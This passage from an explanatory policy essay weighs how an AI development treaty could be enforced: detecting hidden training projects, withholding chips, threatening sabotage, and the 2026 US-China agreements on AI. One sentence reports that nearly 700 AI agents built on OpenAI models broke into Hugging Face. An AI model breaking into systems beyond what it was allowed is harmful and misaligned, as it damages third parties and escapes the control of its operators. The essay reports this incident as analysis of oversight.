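Although 500,000 H100s would be a small share of the world's chips, at 40 percent of full speed they would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about an hour and a half. This matters less under Plan A, because lawful developers keep adding chips and stay ahead. Under a treaty that stopped all large training runs, lawful developers would stop advancing and the hidden project would overtake them. A stricter treaty can therefore make successful cheating more valuable, and would need better detection to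 deter it.

The analysis also depends on how much lawful research reaches the hidden project. A spy can copy a better training method, but the project gains nothing from chips it doesn't have. This is one of the main reasons the plan has lawful developers improve their models mostly by adding chips and much less by inventing new methods. The precaution is sensible but hard to maintain, because companies usually look for cheaper ways to train, and the plan asks them to share their research, which makes their discoveries easier to copy.

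By 2040 in the scenario, lie detectors and verification methods that protect secrets have made governments very confident that no hidden project exists. No lie detector today is reliable enough for this. The AI Futures Project thinks that others would very probably discover a project of this size even without those advances, though it is less sure of this.

Critics reply that rivals would still defect. One reader pointed out that a pause would let lagging countries catch up, and that shared research would then prevent anyone from regaining a lead. If the agreement collapsed, dozens of laboratories might be able to build superintelligence instead of one or two. A government that expected a collapse would have a strong reason to leave first.

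It wouldn't need a hidden project to do so. If China kept its share of about 10 percent, it would have 20 million of the 200 million H100-equivalents in declared data centres on its own soil, 40 times as many as the hidden project. The United States would have far more. Either government could expel the inspectors and start training, just as a host country could have seized an Atomic Development Authority plant. Scher and colleagues recognise this weakness in their treaty. They note that if the world dismantled its AI chips and chip factories, a state that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

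### Withholding chips

A government that openly defects from a treaty is not trying to avoid detection, so only the penalty can deter it. For AI, the obvious penalty is to stop selling the country chips and chipmaking tools. Scher and colleagues propose export controls against states that stay outside the treaty and economic sanctions against violators, before stronger measures to disrupt their work.

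The United States and its partners could cut off most of the world from advanced chips. Nvidia and other American companies design the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. A country building its AI industry on imported chips has no ready alternative. It resembles the countries Miller found easiest to deter from nuclear weapons, which depended on the United States for trade or protection.

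Cutting off a country's supply of new chips would work slowly, because the chips it already owns would keep running for years. If the world's computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, the country's share would fall to about a sixth of what it was after two years. That is a serious loss for a country that wants to compete for a decade, but it comes much too late to stop a training run that takes a few months.

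The threat is weaker still between the United States and China, because the United States already withholds its best chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of them while it built up its own industry. He thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Four days earlier, on 16 November, the Commerce Department had also restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad.

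These controls may well slow China down, but they leave the United States little to withhold if China broke an agreement. To be able to penalize cheating by cutting off chips, the United States would first have to sell China better ones and then be ready to stop. Those sales would strengthen China's AI in the meantime, though they might also weaken its reasons to make its own chips. President Trump said on 20 November that he would keep the restrictions and might sell only older chips. He also acknowledged that China would develop its own if the United States refused to supply them, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

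China can withhold minerals that electronics companies need, though it can't cut the United States off from chips. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until late November, and its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. Each country can therefore hurt the other. But because both are already using these threats in a trade dispute, it would be hard to recognise new restrictions as punishment for an AI violation, or to believe a promise to lift them.

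MIRI's treaty has the same gap for its most powerful members. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, and together they could cut off almost any other country. If one of them cheated, the other would have to judge the evidence and impose the penalty alone. The UN Security Council has never found a good solution to this problem either.

### Threatening sabotage

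In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a penalty that needs no council to impose it. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that rivals would sabotage any state that seemed about to gain a dominating lead in AI. They might begin with spying and cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Each state would expect this and so would have little to gain from trying to gain such a lead. The paper called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It argued that the great powers were already more or less in this position, and that they should make it more stable by being clear about what would provoke an attack and by building large data centres away from cities.

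The proposed sabotage would address two weaknesses of sanctions. No permanent member of the Security Council can veto it, and an attack that succeeds in time removes what the target country stood to gain, even if the two countries trade little.

Deterrence by sabotage depends on detection at least as much as a treaty does. In the Cold War, each side could deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, and it would certainly know that an attack had happened. Sabotage has to come before training is finished, so the saboteur must know that the project exists, where its chips are and roughly how far it has got. If sabotage had a 90 percent chance of success but the saboteur had only a 30 percent chance of discovering the project in time, the combined chance would be 27 percent, which is probably too low to deter a violator. Suppose the violator would lose only 2 units of wasted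 work if the project failed and gain 10 if it succeeded. The combined chance would then have to be more than 83 percent for the expected loss to exceed the expected gain.

Sabotage may also only delay a program. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, but Iran kept adding more. An AI developer whose training run is sabotaged can restart from a saved copy of the partly trained model.

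A government that expected attacks would also have a reason to build underground, as Iran did. It might scatter its data centres and refuse to tell inspectors where they were. The threat of attack is most believable against projects that need 100,000 chips or more in one place, because those are the hardest to hide, and much less believable against the smaller or scattered projects that verifiers already expect to miss.

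No agreed line separates an ordinary commercial training run from a bid for dominance, and the two may look the same from outside. A government that attacked on a false alarm would destroy another great power's lawful property and might start a war.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The risk of such a mistake is one reason for the two governments to talk. After Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". It also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

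Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told the American broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that acts by itself, breaking into computers in either country. This had already happened to companies. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

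Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI, according to Bessent the next day, was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Compliance would be very hard to check from outside, because the same software can advise an officer or act without one. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under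 human control.

As announced, neither the dialogue nor the incident channel limits how either country develops AI. They don't cap training, require anyone to count chips or let inspectors into data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent wanted the dialogue to let the two countries notify each other of threats. That could still be useful if one government mistook an accident for an attack, or was considering sabotage on doubtful evidence. The domestic reporting rules that Triolo described would also be a first step towards the declarations that any treaty on AI development would need.

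After the trip, Trump said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "whoever wins SI wins". In Shenzhen, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which would presumably include a treaty like MIRI's.
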